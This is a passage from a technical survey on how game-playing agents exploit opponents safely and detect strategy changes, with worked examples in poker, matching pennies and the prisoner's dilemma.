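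No program changed during a match, but PsOpti4 had a later and weaker variant, PsOpti6, so the results also show what would happen to an agent that kept the same response after a switch. The best response to PsOpti4 won 137 a hand against it but lost 163 a hand to PsOpti6, so each hand after an unnoticed change would have cancelled the profit from about 1.2 earlier hands. The restricted Nash response won 85 a hand against PsOpti4 and 112 against PsOpti6. A good hedge can therefore change the break-even point in poker, which no hedge can do in the matching-pennies example.

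*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* compares a restricted response directly with a plain mixture in Leduc hold'em, the six-card poker game. Both agents modelled the opponent the same way. The mixture played the best response half the time and equilibrium otherwise, while the restricted response set p at 0.5 for every decision. Over 24 opponents, the mixture gained an average of 0.227 chips a hand and the restricted response 0.193. But the most exploitable strategy the mixture played had an exploitability of 2.04, compared with 0.14 for the restricted response. A best response often takes extreme actions for very small expected gains, and a mixture still takes all of those actions, but less often.

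### Where the model is least reliable

Using a single value of p treats every part of the model as equally reliable, even though the agent sees the first decision of a poker hand every time and some later decisions hardly ever. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) showed the effect against a program that plays slightly too aggressively. With models built from fewer than 100,000 games, raising p made the restricted Nash response more exploitable and less profitable. Even with a million games, the response earned more against the model at high values of p but less against the real program.

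Johanson and Bowling's data-biased response sets p separately for each situation. One version uses

p = P × n/(s + n),

where n is the number of times the agent has seen the opponent act in that situation, s is a constant, and P is a ceiling chosen by the designer. With s and P both at 1, p is 0 for a situation the agent has never seen, 0.5 after one observation and 0.9 after nine. Where there are no data, the agent prepares for the worst case. This version didn't lose profit at high settings in the way the restricted Nash response did, but a version that gave full weight to the model after one observation did. A third version, in which p rose in a straight line over the first ten observations, remained useful even with very little data. With 100 or 1,000 games it gained only slightly, but it became only slightly more exploitable as long as P was below 1.

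The formula does not depend on how old the observations are. After a thousand observations in one situation, p is almost at its maximum, and it stays there when the opponent changes its behaviour. A data-biased response therefore protects the agent when data is scarce, but not when it is stale, unless the designer counts only recent observations or keeps P low.

Another difficulty is that both methods solve the whole game again whenever the model changes. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, proposed safe exploitation search, which starts from a precomputed strategy close to equilibrium and improves only the part of the game the players have reached. From the opponent's play so far, the agent estimates which hidden cards the opponent is likely to hold. It then looks for the strategy with the highest value of

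α × (average improvement over the likely cards) + (1 − α) × (improvement in the worst case).

The model affects only the estimate of the cards. For the rest of the hand, the agent assumes that the opponent will play well.

This restraint helped when the model was slightly wrong. In a shortened form of Texas hold'em, Liu and colleagues compared the search with a version that also used the model to predict the opponent's later play. With α at 0, both considered only the worst case, and each won 5.2. With α at 0.3, the search won 6.2 and the other version 1.6. With α at 1, the search still won 3.3, but the other version lost 89 and was about eighteen times as exploitable.

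Liu and colleagues also proved an upper limit on exploitability, which applies only while (2τ + 1)α is less than 1. Here τ is the largest relative difference between the estimated card probabilities and those at equilibrium. If the agent thinks some hand is twice as likely as it would be at equilibrium, τ is at least 1 and α must be below a third. The agent must therefore be most careful with the opponents who stray furthest from equilibrium, who are often the most profitable to exploit. The limit still holds after an opponent switches strategy, because it depends on how far the estimate is from equilibrium, not on the opponent's current play. The companion guarantee on winnings weakens as the estimate becomes less accurate.

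Ge and colleagues object that this approach may not always keep the agent safe or increase its profits. They also consider the usual standard of safety too strict, because in large games even a program that doesn't try to exploit anyone is somewhat exploitable. They propose a looser standard, which they call Adaptation Safety.

### Partners with interests of their own

An opponent that acts in its own interest does the agent as much harm as possible in a zero-sum game, but not necessarily in other games. Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, account for this with Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety. The agent assumes that the opponent follows the prediction with probability w and otherwise plays its own best response to the agent's strategy. The agent then picks the strategy that earns the most under that assumption, considering only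 strategies whose worst-case payoff is at most r below what the safe strategy guarantees. The method is named after Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it.

Damer and Gini illustrate the method with a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors that leaves some room for cooperation. The agent predicts Rock, and r is large enough to allow any strategy. If w is below 0.6, the agent mixes two moves and earns 0.7, whether the opponent plays Rock or best-responds. At 0.6 it switches to the best response to Rock, which earns 1.5 if the prediction is right and loses 0.5 if the opponent best-responds. Compared with the mix, this is 0.8 better in the first case and 1.2 worse in the second, so on average it does at least as well only if the prediction has at least a 60% chance of being right.

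The limit set by r holds against any opponent, so it still holds if the opponent changes its behaviour. The benefit of w depends on what the opponent does once it stops behaving as predicted, and a spiteful opponent may do more damage than one that pursues its own interest. The method also plans one round at a time, and in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma it always defects. The agent would have to choose among strategies for the whole repeated game to take into account the value of cooperating with Tit-for-Tat.

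*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes an extension of restricted Nash response to games with more than two players. Each opponent follows its own model with its own probability, and otherwise plays a best response.

### Staking what the opponent has given away

The limits described so far apply to each round separately. Ganzfried and Sandholm instead limit the agent's loss over the whole match by letting it risk only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) explains that they call these mistakes gifts and keep a running count of them. In one version, the agent starts by playing an equilibrium strategy and acts on its model only as far as its expected winnings so far would cover the possible loss. Expected winnings are averaged over the agent's own random choices, so a lucky streak doesn't let it risk more.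 Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that no agent could exploit opponents without putting the value of the game at risk.

Under this rule, the agent can never start exploiting its opponent in matching pennies. Tossing a coin earns zero on average against the player who chooses Heads 80% of the time, so the agent receives no gifts and has nothing to risk. The rule only helps in games where some mistakes, such as folding an unbeatable hand in poker, lower the opponent's expected payoff even against equilibrium play.

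McCracken and Bowling had already proposed a method, Safe Policy Selection, that gives the agent a small grant each round, which it can stake even if it has won nothing. In round t the grant is β/t, where β is the most the agent can fall below its guaranteed payoff in one round. The agent's allowance, ε, is the sum of its grants plus its expected winnings above the guaranteed payoff, minus its losses. In every round it plays the ε-safe strategy that does best against its model. Since it never stakes more than the allowance, its expected total can't fall below the guaranteed amount by more than the sum of the grants. In matching pennies, where β is 1, the grants add up to about 7.5 over 1,000 rounds. The average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer.

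McCracken and Bowling tried the method on 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition. In each of fifty tournaments, every program played 1,000 rounds against every other. With the safety rule, 15 of the 24 programs scored significantly higher, and none scored significantly lower. The weakest program's score rose from −19,674 to 101, while the winner's barely changed, from 4,123 to 4,116. A standard algorithm that chose between the model's advice and random play also helped the weak programs, but it significantly lowered the scores of five of the stronger ones.

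The guarantee holds however often the opponent switches, provided the agent knows the payoffs and can observe the opponent's actions. McCracken and Bowling warn that it does not hold when actions also change the state of the game. It protects only the guaranteed payoff, not any winnings above it. After a hundred rounds with average results against the 80% Heads player, the agent is 60 points ahead and has an allowance of about 65. If the player then switches to 20% Heads and the agent keeps its old model, the rule lets it keep playing Heads for about 108 more rounds. By then it has lost all its winnings and about 5 points more.

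Damer and Gini saw this problem in their experiments. Their opponent kept to one strategy for fifty rounds while it watched the agent, then began to exploit what it had seen. By then, the agents using Safe Policy Selection had built up such large allowances that they didn't retreat until their predictions changed. A WoLF-based learner, which made no predictions, reacted sooner.

An agent can protect most of its winnings by capping the allowance. The original guarantee still holds, because a cap can only reduce what the agent stakes. With a cap of five points, ignoring the small grants, the always-Heads agent stops once it falls five points below its best total, just as it would with a CUSUM alarm at five steps. It then has almost no allowance left, and tossing a coin wins nothing to rebuild it, so the agent needs some other reason to start trusting a model again.

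## Playing more cautiously when a shift is suspected

Any fixed level of trust in a model is too low while the model is right and too high once the opponent has changed, so several systems adjust their caution during play. Each has a reference strategy, or anchor, that the agent departs from to exploit an opponent and returns to when in doubt. In poker, the anchor is usually an equilibrium strategy. The systems differ in what triggers the return to the anchor and in what limits the agent's losses if nothing triggers it.

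### Choosing between a greedy and a safe policy

*Greedy when Sure and Conservative when Uncertain about the Opponents* (Fu, Tian and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called GSCU. Before play, GSCU learns to summarise an opponent's strategy as a short list of numbers, called an embedding. It also learns a single best response that takes the embedding as input, instead of the separate prepared responses that BPR+ needs. During play, it keeps a probability distribution over embeddings and updates it as the opponent acts. It never has to decide which known type it is facing, which should help when an opponent falls between two types.

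GSCU has a greedy policy, which responds to the current estimate, and a fixed conservative policy. An adversarial bandit algorithm chooses between them. This kind of algorithm treats each policy as a slot machine and assumes nothing about how the payoffs arise. Exp3, the best-known example, gives each policy a weight that grows exponentially with its estimated total payoff, and picks policies at random according to their weights.

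Fu and colleagues claim that this gains "a theoretically better regret than adhering to either" policy, where regret is the shortfall relative to whichever policy turns out better overall. An agent that commits to one policy in advance may pick the wrong one, and its regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. With two policies and payoffs between −1 and 1, the standard upper bound on Exp3's expected regret is about 3.3√T, which is 333 points over 10,000 rounds, or 0.03 a round.

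In matching pennies, where the conservative policy is the coin toss, the agent's expected total therefore can't fall more than 333 points below zero in 10,000 rounds, however often the opponent switches. But the agent can still lose what it has already won. After 1,000 good rounds against the 80% Heads player, the greedy policy is 600 points ahead, and Exp3 will keep choosing it until later losses have used up most of that lead. Safe Policy Selection has the same weakness.

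The guarantee also offers little protection in the rounds just after a switch. If the player switches between 80% and 20% Heads every 16 rounds and the greedy policy always takes eight rounds to catch up, that policy only breaks even, as does tossing a coin. An agent with no regret could therefore also earn nothing. But an agent that tossed a coin for eight rounds after each switch and then played greedily would earn 0.3 a round. The usual measure of regret does not count this missed gain because it compares the agent only with the best fixed choice, as *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) explains.

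Exp3.S, a variant of Exp3, is designed to do nearly as well as the best sequence of choices that changes a limited number of times. In every round it moves a small share of the total weight to each policy, so no policy's weight falls too low to recover, much as BPR+ keeps every belief above a minimum. Its regret grows as slowly as any algorithm's can, but *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (2021) notes that the designer has to know the number of changes in advance.

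Even this stronger guarantee is too weak to ensure good timing. With phases of a hundred rounds, tossing a coin during the eight bad rounds saves 4.8 points per switch, or about 480 points over 10,000 rounds, but requires the agent to change policy about 200 times. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a regret of order √(nKS ln(nK/S)) for another variant, Exp3.P, over n rounds with K policies and S changes. Here that is about 4,300 points, nine times what good timing could save. Zhu, Du and colleagues, in *Exp3.P-Based Autonomous Decision Algorithm Against Nonstationary Opponents With Partially Known Policies*, use Exp3.P in a system that closely resembles GSCU. In both systems, the agent's safety just after a switch depends mainly on how quickly its estimate of the opponent changes, which the regret guarantee doesn't cover.

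Ordinary regret also takes the opponent's moves as given, although the opponent might have behaved differently if the agent had been more cautious. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) uses policy regret, which accounts for such reactions. It gives a policy regret guarantee for a version of Exp3.S that repeats each choice for a batch of rounds. The guarantee requires the opponent to have a limited memory, so that its reactions to choices from earlier batches affect only the start of each batch.

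An agent can limit its losses relative to its safe strategy more tightly than Exp3 does. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) presents an algorithm that keeps this expected loss below a constant, however long the game lasts, provided the safe strategy plays every action with some minimum probability, as the coin toss does. The algorithm's regret against any other fixed strategy grows roughly as √T, so it still wins in proportion to T against an opponent like the 80% Heads player. If that player plays Heads only 20% of the time for half the game, however, no fixed strategy makes a profit, and the algorithm guarantees only the limit on losses. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) gives a similar limit, which grows with the logarithm of T, for problems in which the agent chooses several actions at once.

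Fu and colleagues tested GSCU in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, and in a predator-prey game, against familiar, unfamiliar, mixed and adaptive opponents. They report that it did better than earlier methods. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*, later compared it with their own method, PACE, which trains an agent to seek out revealing situations. In Kuhn poker, GSCU improved over 100 hands against unfamiliar opponents but started from a low level, because its conservative policy was the equilibrium strategy and didn't try to exploit anyone. PACE averaged 0.047 a hand, compared with 0.027 for the best of the other methods.

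GSCU's caution did more damage in a cooperative cooking game, where the agent had to find out which dish its partner wanted to serve. The conservative policy was a general-purpose one that rarely made that dish, so the partner mostly stood still and revealed almost nothing. Like an agent that keeps defecting against Tit-for-Tat, GSCU's agent behaved in a way that kept it from seeing the responses it needed to learn from. GSCU and the other comparison methods succeeded about 10% of the time, and PACE 55%. GSCU was also at a disadvantage because it updates its greedy policy once per episode and the game lasted only five episodes.

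### A budget for leaving the anchor

*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines a change detector with a limit on how far the agent may move from its anchor over a whole session. The detector compares the opponent's recent actions with its earlier ones using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the average of two distributions' Kullback-Leibler divergences from their midpoint.

If a player switches from 80% Heads to 20%, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the old and new strategies is about 0.19. Ten rounds after the switch, a window of the last twenty rounds typically contains ten Heads and ten Tails, and its divergence from the old strategy is about 0.05. An agent with a threshold of 0.05 would usually react at about that point. A player who hasn't switched produces ten or fewer Heads in only about 0.3% of twenty-round windows.

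SafeAdapt returns to the anchor when the divergence passes the threshold. A smaller divergence only makes it more cautious. It also stays closer to the anchor when it has seen little of the opponent or when its estimates are uncertain.

Below the threshold, the agent considers several mixtures of the anchor and a more exploitative strategy. For each mixture, one network estimates the chance of a significant loss if the agent uses it once and then returns to the anchor. The agent rejects mixtures where this chance is too high. Another network estimates the value of the later opportunities the agent would give up, because each departure from the anchor uses up part of a limited budget. The agent then picks the remaining mixture with the largest expected gain after subtracting that value.

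The budget, B, limits the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences between the agent's strategy and the anchor over all its decisions in a session. The agent deducts each divergence from the budget as it occurs. Returning to the anchor uses none of the budget but doesn't restore any.

This limits how much the agent's expected result can differ from the anchor's. By the chain rule for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the divergence between their distributions over whole sessions is the expected sum of the divergences at each decision, which is at most B. The probability of any event therefore differs by at most √(B/2) between the two distributions, by Pinsker's inequality. If the session's result always lies between −U and U, the expected results can differ by at most 2U × √(B/2) = U√(2B).

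The proof assumes that the anchor would face the same opponent, meaning one that responds to any given history in the same way. That opponent may switch strategy at any time, and the bound still holds if the detector misses the change.

Matching pennies shows how loose the bound can be. With the coin toss as the anchor, playing Heads with certainty in a single round uses ln 2, or about 0.69, which is more than a total budget of 0.08. Spread evenly over a hundred rounds, that budget lets the agent play Heads 52% of the time. The agent then earns 2.4 points in total against the opponent who plays Heads 80% of the time, and loses at most 4 against any opponent. The formula allows a loss of 40, because U is 100 for the session.

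The guarantee is no tighter in Leduc hold'em, where a player can lose at most 13 chips a hand with the usual bet sizes. A budget of 0.08 then allows the agent to do up to 5.2 chips a hand worse than the anchor. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* puts the exploitability of the worst possible strategy in that game at about 6.1 chips, so the guarantee rules out very little. The evidence that the budget protects the agent comes from the experiments in which Hu and colleagues varied the budget.

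| Session budget (B) | Largest departure from the anchor's value | Gain against weak opponents | Result against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14U | +0.0258 | −0.0047 |
| 0.02 | 0.20U | +0.0443 | −0.0083 |
| 0.04 | 0.28U | +0.0629 | −0.0121 |
| 0.08 | 0.40U | +0.0754 | −0.0196 |
| No limit | No bound | +0.1037 | −0.0915 |

All results are relative to the anchor. Compared with the largest budget, removing the limit raised the gain by about 38% but made the worst loss almost five times as large.

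In the main comparison, Hu and colleagues tested SafeAdapt and other methods against opponents not used in training. They measured recovery as the number of hands after a switch until the agent again does better than the anchor for several hands in a row.

| Method | Gain against weak opponents | Result against the worst opponent | Hands to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the model | +0.1102 | −0.1846 | 44.6 |
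| Restricted Nash response | +0.0412 | −0.0417 | 28.2 |
| Safe exploitation search | +0.0558 | −0.0346 | 19.4 |
| StratFormer | +0.0664 | −0.0448 | 17.6 |
| SafeAdapt | +0.0718 | −0.0126 | 8.9 |

SafeAdapt achieved 65% of the plain best response's gain, and its worst loss was 7% as large. The best response recovered slowest, which fits the earlier examples of agents that rely fully on a stale model.

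Hu and colleagues then tested four kinds of change in the opponent. SafeAdapt recovered in 8.6 hands when the opponent switched abruptly from tight play (entering few pots) to loose play, in 9.8 when it switched abruptly from aggressive to passive play, and in 8.1 when it drifted over 20 to 40 hands. Recovery took 11.9 hands in the fourth test, called bait-and-switch, in which the opponent first encouraged one model of its play and then punished reliance on it. The method of Ge and colleagues, the strongest of the search methods, took between 15.3 and 22.5 hands across the four tests.

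The detector identified bait-and-switch most reliably and drift least reliably, yet bait-and-switch caused the largest losses and drift the smallest. The size of the loss therefore depended more on how the opponent used the change than on how reliably the detector identified it. The network that estimates the risk of each departure was also least accurate after a bait-and-switch, when the average loss it allowed rose from 0.0119 to 0.0251.

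These opponents switched at a hand chosen in advance, and nobody has tested SafeAdapt against a deceiver that waits until the agent has moved furthest from its anchor. A small separate run suggests that SafeAdapt's departures from the anchor don't always matter much. Over 840 hands of Leduc, it allowed a departure on 142 of 227 occasions, but the departures changed the result in only 2 of 96 test groups.

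The agent can track the budget in a game of any size, because the calculation needs only the probabilities of the agent's own actions. In a simplified form of two-player no-limit hold'em, SafeAdapt won 42.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand more than its anchor and did at most 9.6 thousandths worse against any opponent.

### Checking every strategy before playing it

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* limits losses more directly, using a method called confidence-scheduled restricted responses (CS-RNR). Before playing a new strategy, the agent calculates the strategy's exploitability, which serves as a certificate. It plays the strategy only if this figure is within a budget set by the designer.

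The agent first needs evidence that the opponent can be exploited. It counts the opponent's actions in 12 kinds of situation and puts a confidence sequence around each frequency. This is a range that stays valid however often the agent checks it, like the e-process alarms described earlier. The agent acts on a frequency only if the whole range is more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. Against a fixed opponent, the chance that it ever does so by mistake during a match is at most 5%.

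The opponent model then uses the end of the range nearest to equilibrium. In matching pennies, if the opponent plays Heads in 80 of 100 rounds, the range would run from about 62% to 98%, so the agent would assume 62% Heads, the smallest deviation from equilibrium consistent with the evidence.

The agent uses this model to compute restricted Nash responses at several levels of p, from 0 to 0.9. It reviews its choice of level six times in an 800-hand match. At each review it recalculates the current level's certificate, steps down if the certificate is over budget, and otherwise tries up to two higher levels. It checks each level separately because exploitability doesn't always rise smoothly with p.

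A certificate doesn't depend on the opponent model, so its bound still holds if the opponent changes unnoticed. If a strategy's certificate is 0.15, no opponent strategy can push the agent's expected result for the hand more than 0.15 below the value of the game. This includes any strategy the opponent switches to between hands, even the best reply from an opponent that knows the agent's strategy. A wrong model can lead the agent to play something unprofitable, but it can't raise the limit on the loss.

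In matching pennies, an agent that plays Heads 57.5% of the time has a certificate of 0.15, so it never loses more than 0.15 a round on average. It earns 0.09 a round against the opponent that plays Heads 80% of the time, and loses 0.09 a round after that opponent switches to 20%. CS-RNR would not find this strategy, because restricted Nash responses in this game go straight from tossing a fair coin to always playing Heads.

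The bound applies to the expected loss, so the agent can still lose more through bad luck. It also applies to each hand separately. With a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, the agent's expected loss over 800 hands could reach 120 chips without exceeding the bound.

In the main test, CS-RNR played 24 fixed opponents in Leduc hold'em, ten times each, with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand. Half the opponents made one or two isolated blunders, and half played slightly wrong everywhere. The comparison methods included a binary gate, which tests a suspected weakness on about one hand in ten and switches to a full best response only after its winnings confirm the weakness. The table gives average gains over the last fifth of each match.

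| Method | Gain per hand | Highest exploitability of any strategy it played |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Mixture of best response and equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Binary gate | 0.034 | Not limited |

CS-RNR earned 6.2 times as much as the gate and stayed within its budget. The gate lost to three opponents because it kept giving up winnings on inconclusive tests. The mixture earned slightly more than CS-RNR, but one of its strategies was exploitable for 13.6 times the budget. None of the 24 opponents exploited it, so the mixture would have looked better on winnings alone.

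Other tests used opponents that did take advantage. In one, the opponent showed an obvious weakness and, once the agent began to exploit it, switched to the best reply to the agent's strategy. CS-RNR lost 0.009 chips a hand over the match. The same system without a budget lost 1.25 a hand, and more than 3 in some hands. Against an opponent that recalculated its best reply whenever the agent changed strategy, CS-RNR's worst expected loss was 0.063, exactly what the certificate allowed. Without a budget, the system lost 1.79 a hand. In the 36,000 hands checked across three games, the expected loss never exceeded the certificate by more than a small numerical tolerance.

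The caution that makes CS-RNR safer also makes it miss opportunities. The best response to each opponent's true strategy earned more than five times as much as CS-RNR. Small weaknesses take many hands to confirm. If an opponent takes some action 28% of the time when the equilibrium rate is 10%, the agent needs around a thousand observations of that situation to confirm the weakness, but 800 hands provide between 40 and 155. Of the 12 opponents that played slightly wrong in every situation, a version of CS-RNR tuned for long matches exploited one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000.

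The agent also has to calculate an equilibrium, a restricted response and an exact worst case, which is practical only in small games. In Leduc hold'em, which has 288 decision situations, a restricted response took 6.6 seconds to compute and its certificate took 3 milliseconds. In a larger version with 780 situations, the response took 35 seconds. In full-size poker, the agent could only approximate the most damaging opponent. An approximate search may miss the best reply, which would make the certificate too low. A safe approximation would have to err on the high side, and *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* leaves finding one to future work.

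### Detecting a change or capping the exposure

SafeAdapt has both a detector and a cap, so Hu and colleagues could remove each in turn and retrain the system.

| Version | Gain against weak opponents | Result against the worst opponent | Hands to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | +0.0718 | −0.0126 | 8.9 |
| Without the shift detector | +0.0675 | −0.0358 | 24.9 |
| Without the session budget | +0.0783 | −0.0506 | 18.7 |

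Removing the budget did more harm in the worst case than removing the detector, which slowed recovery more. The detector slightly raised the gain, even though it sometimes makes the agent retreat needlessly. The budget slightly reduced the gain.

A detector works much better than a cap when a change is easy to see. In matching pennies, an agent with a CUSUM alarm at five steps can play the full best response, win 60 points in a hundred rounds, and lose 4.7 after the switch. An agent that relies only on the cap of 0.15 wins 9 points in those hundred rounds and loses them all in the next hundred. The cap reduces the loss in each round played on a stale model but doesn't stop the agent from using that model.

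The detector misses some changes, though. SafeAdapt compares only the opponent's public actions, so it can't detect that a poker player who raises as often as before now does so with stronger cards. An agent that calls those raises loses more than it expects, although the cap still applies. A detector also offers little protection against an opponent that does most of its damage before the alarm. In CS-RNR's tests against such opponents, a system with the same detector as the full system but no budget still lost more than a chip a hand.

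CS-RNR is weak in the opposite way, because it has no test for change. It counts evidence from the first hand onward and tests whether the opponent deviates from equilibrium, not whether it still deviates as before. Suppose the matching-pennies player switches to 20% Heads after 400 rounds, while an agent with CS-RNR's evidence rule is playing Heads 57.5% of the time. The agent would take about 95 rounds to return to 50% Heads, losing about 8.5 points in the meantime. It would not have enough evidence to bet on Tails until about 1,190 rounds after the switch. In one of the Leduc tests, the opponent played equilibrium for 400 hands before it began to make large mistakes. The agent stayed at equilibrium, which was safe but earned nothing.

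In a long match, SafeAdapt's cap covers the whole session but relies on a loose formula, while CS-RNR's cap is exact but resets every hand. An agent in a small game could combine the two by adding up the certificates of the strategies it has played and returning permanently to the anchor when the sum reaches a limit. Its total expected loss could then never exceed that limit, whatever the opponent did. Safe Policy Selection uses similar accounting but also lets the agent risk what it has won.

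### How trust returns

An agent that has retreated to its anchor needs a way to leave it again. GSCU has no separate rule for this. Its bandit algorithm occasionally tries the greedy policy and chooses it more often if it earns good rewards. These trials lose little reward in a zero-sum game, but in the cooking game a few isolated attempts were not enough to get the partner to reveal its goal.

SafeAdapt stops playing the anchor when the opponent's recent and earlier behaviour become similar again. If the earlier record gave equal weight to the whole past, this could take as long as the old phase had lasted. In the experiments the agent was usually making a profit again within about ten hands, so its learned summaries evidently adapt faster than that. But it never regains the budget it has used, and once the budget is gone it plays the anchor for the rest of the session, so it is worth saving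 some. In a test where the best opportunities came late, SafeAdapt had used 22% of its budget before they arrived and had enough left for 78% of them. A version that ignored the future value of the budget had used 33% and had enough left for 63%.

CS-RNR restores trust gradually but can withdraw it quickly. An agent starting from the anchor needs at least three reviews to reach the highest level of p, because p can rise by at most two levels per review. It can fall all the way back to the anchor in a single review if the evidence disappears or the certificates exceed the budget. Against one opponent that called too often, p typically rose to 0.7 and later fell to 0.5 when an updated model raised the certificate.

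Other methods discard all past observations. PACE clears its record and starts exploring again when falling rewards suggest that a partner has changed. In the cooking game, it succeeded 43.5% of the time when the partner changed after five of ten episodes, compared with 55.3% when the partner stayed the same. An agent can also restart on a fixed schedule, without having to detect a change. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that discarding all observations at planned intervals is close to the best an agent can do when conditions change slowly. Like the expiry times in R-max#, restarts give the agent a chance to discover that an opponent has stopped playing Bully.

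Trust can also depend on how much reward the agent has earned. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) describes an agent that may experiment only while its total reward stays above a set share of what a default action would have earned. Against Bully in the prisoner's dilemma, with defection as the default and the share at 90%, the agent can make one cooperative probe every ten rounds, which is the best rate for phases of a hundred rounds. The agent's allowance for experiments grows back over time, whereas SafeAdapt's doesn't. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* discusses PhasedAggression, an algorithm by Even-Dar and colleagues that mixes a baseline with a learning method and uses the results to decide when to raise the learning method's weight and when to restart.

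A deceiver can exploit a rule that restores trust after good behaviour. Suppose that after each alarm the matching-pennies agent chooses by coin toss for twenty rounds, then returns to always playing Heads if the opponent has mostly played Heads. The opponent loses nothing on average by playing Heads during those twenty rounds, because the agent is choosing at random. It can then play Tails five times, win 5 points before the next alarm, and start again. The agent loses an average of 0.2 points a round while this continues. Watching for a hundred rounds instead only reduces the loss to about 0.05 points a round.

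If the agent tests the opponent with a small stake instead of only watching, the opponent loses points while setting up the trick. If the agent plays Heads 62.5% of the time during the trial, an opponent that shows 80% Heads loses 0.15 points a round. After 34 rounds, the opponent has lost more than the 5 points it can win by switching.

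## Cooperation, betrayal and deliberate switches

In a partnership, switching to the safe strategy ends cooperation that benefits both sides. *Safe Equilibrium* points out that a maximin strategy assumes the other players want to minimise the agent's payoff, even when this would hurt them too.

### When a false alarm ends cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent whose alarm comes late keeps cooperating with a Bully and loses 1 point a round. A false alarm can end cooperation with a Tit-for-Tat partner, and each player then loses 2 points a round while the breakdown lasts.

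A Tit-for-Tat partner never defects first, so false alarms arise only if the agent observes moves imperfectly. Suppose the agent misreads one in five of its partner's moves and learns its own payoffs only after the game. A cooperative partner then seems to defect 20% of the time and a Bully 80%. The matching-pennies player's rates of playing Tails were the same, so the CUSUM test has the same detection delays and false-alarm times as before.

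The agent needs to tolerate some apparent defections. If it and its partner both play Tit-for-Tat and answer each one, every misread move sets off a chain of retaliation, and they average only 2 points a round.

How much tolerance an agent needs depends on what it does after an alarm. The table shows each agent's average loss over 1,000 rounds of cooperation and a final betrayal, counted up to the alarm. One agent never cooperates again after an alarm. The other defects for ten rounds and then resumes cooperating, so it loses 20 points for each false alarm.

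| Alarm at (net steps) | Mean rounds to a false alarm | Loss if the agent never forgives | Loss if it forgives after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,265 | 388 | 17 |
| 6 | 9,090 | 115 | 12 |
| 7 | 36,395 | 38 | 12 |
| 8 | 145,620 | 20 | 13 |
| 9 | 582,525 | 16 | 14 |
| 10 | 2,330,150 | 17 | 16 |

An agent that never forgives should wait for nine steps before raising an alarm, because a single false alarm can make it lose hundreds of points. An agent that forgives can raise the alarm after six or seven steps, so it catches real betrayals sooner.

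But forgiving a partner that really has become a Bully loses many points. With the alarm at six steps, the agent trusts the Bully for about 9.4 rounds, defects for ten, and then trusts it again. Over 1,000 rounds, it loses about 490 points compared with constant defection. If it doubles the length of each punishment (10 rounds, then 20, then 40), it trusts the Bully only seven times and loses about 66 points. However, a partner who becomes cooperative again after a long absence may then have to wait hundreds of rounds for another chance.

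### Answering in degrees

An agent can also adjust to a partner gradually, without waiting for an alarm that signals a change. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) tests this in two small video games where cooperation can be recognised only over many moves. In one, the players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other player, so frequent firing counts as defection. In the other, each player prefers one of two fruits, and a defector takes both.

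The researchers trained a cooperative policy and a defecting policy, and mixed them in different proportions to get intermediate degrees of cooperation. A neural network trained on examples of the two extremes estimated the partner's degree of cooperation from its recent behaviour. The agent then responded with a degree slightly higher than the estimate.

The small extra amount of cooperation lets two defectors stop defecting. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, if each player cooperates five percentage points more often than the other did, two players who start by always defecting reach full cooperation after twenty adjustments. A player this generous loses only 0.05 points a round against a Bully. In both video games, two copies of the agent started out defecting and ended up cooperating fully.

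Wang and colleagues also tested the agent with a partner that alternated between the cooperative and defecting policies. The agent earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the pair's combined earnings were higher than if the agent had always defected. But the partner switched on a fixed schedule regardless of how the agent treated it, so the agent might have earned most for itself by always defecting.

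Detection became less accurate when the partner switched quickly, because the partner could change again before the agent adjusted. In the apple game, the agent moved its own degree of cooperation only 2% of the way towards the latest estimate at each step. Even with perfect estimates, it would need about 34 steps to make half the adjustment and 114 to make 90% of it.

### Enforcing an agreement with a test

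Capitaine and colleagues ask when the threat of punishment can sustain an agreement if nobody can be certain that someone has broken it. In their game, the players agree on strategies that may be random, such as cooperating with 80% probability. They see each other's actions but not the probabilities behind them. Auditors looking for manipulation in company accounts face a similar problem, as do anti-doping agencies tracking an athlete's biological markers over time.

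The players keep a score, called an e-process, for each player. Every action multiplies that player's score by the action's frequency in their record so far, divided by the probability they agreed to give it. The record starts with one imaginary instance of each action, so that no frequency is zero. If a player who agreed to cooperate 80% of the time defects in the first three rounds, their score rises to about 31. With N players, punishment begins when anyone's score reaches N/γ, which is 200 for two players and a γ of 1%. Everyone then switches permanently to an equilibrium of the single-round game, which is constant defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

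The strategy works if the test meets two conditions. First, the chance of ever wrongly accusing any one player must be at most γ/N, which keeps the overall chance of a wrongful punishment below γ. Second, if a player departs from the agreement by more than a chosen margin ε, the expected time until punishment must be finite. Smaller departures may go unnoticed, but they can raise the player's payoff by at most ε, where payoffs range from 0 to 1.

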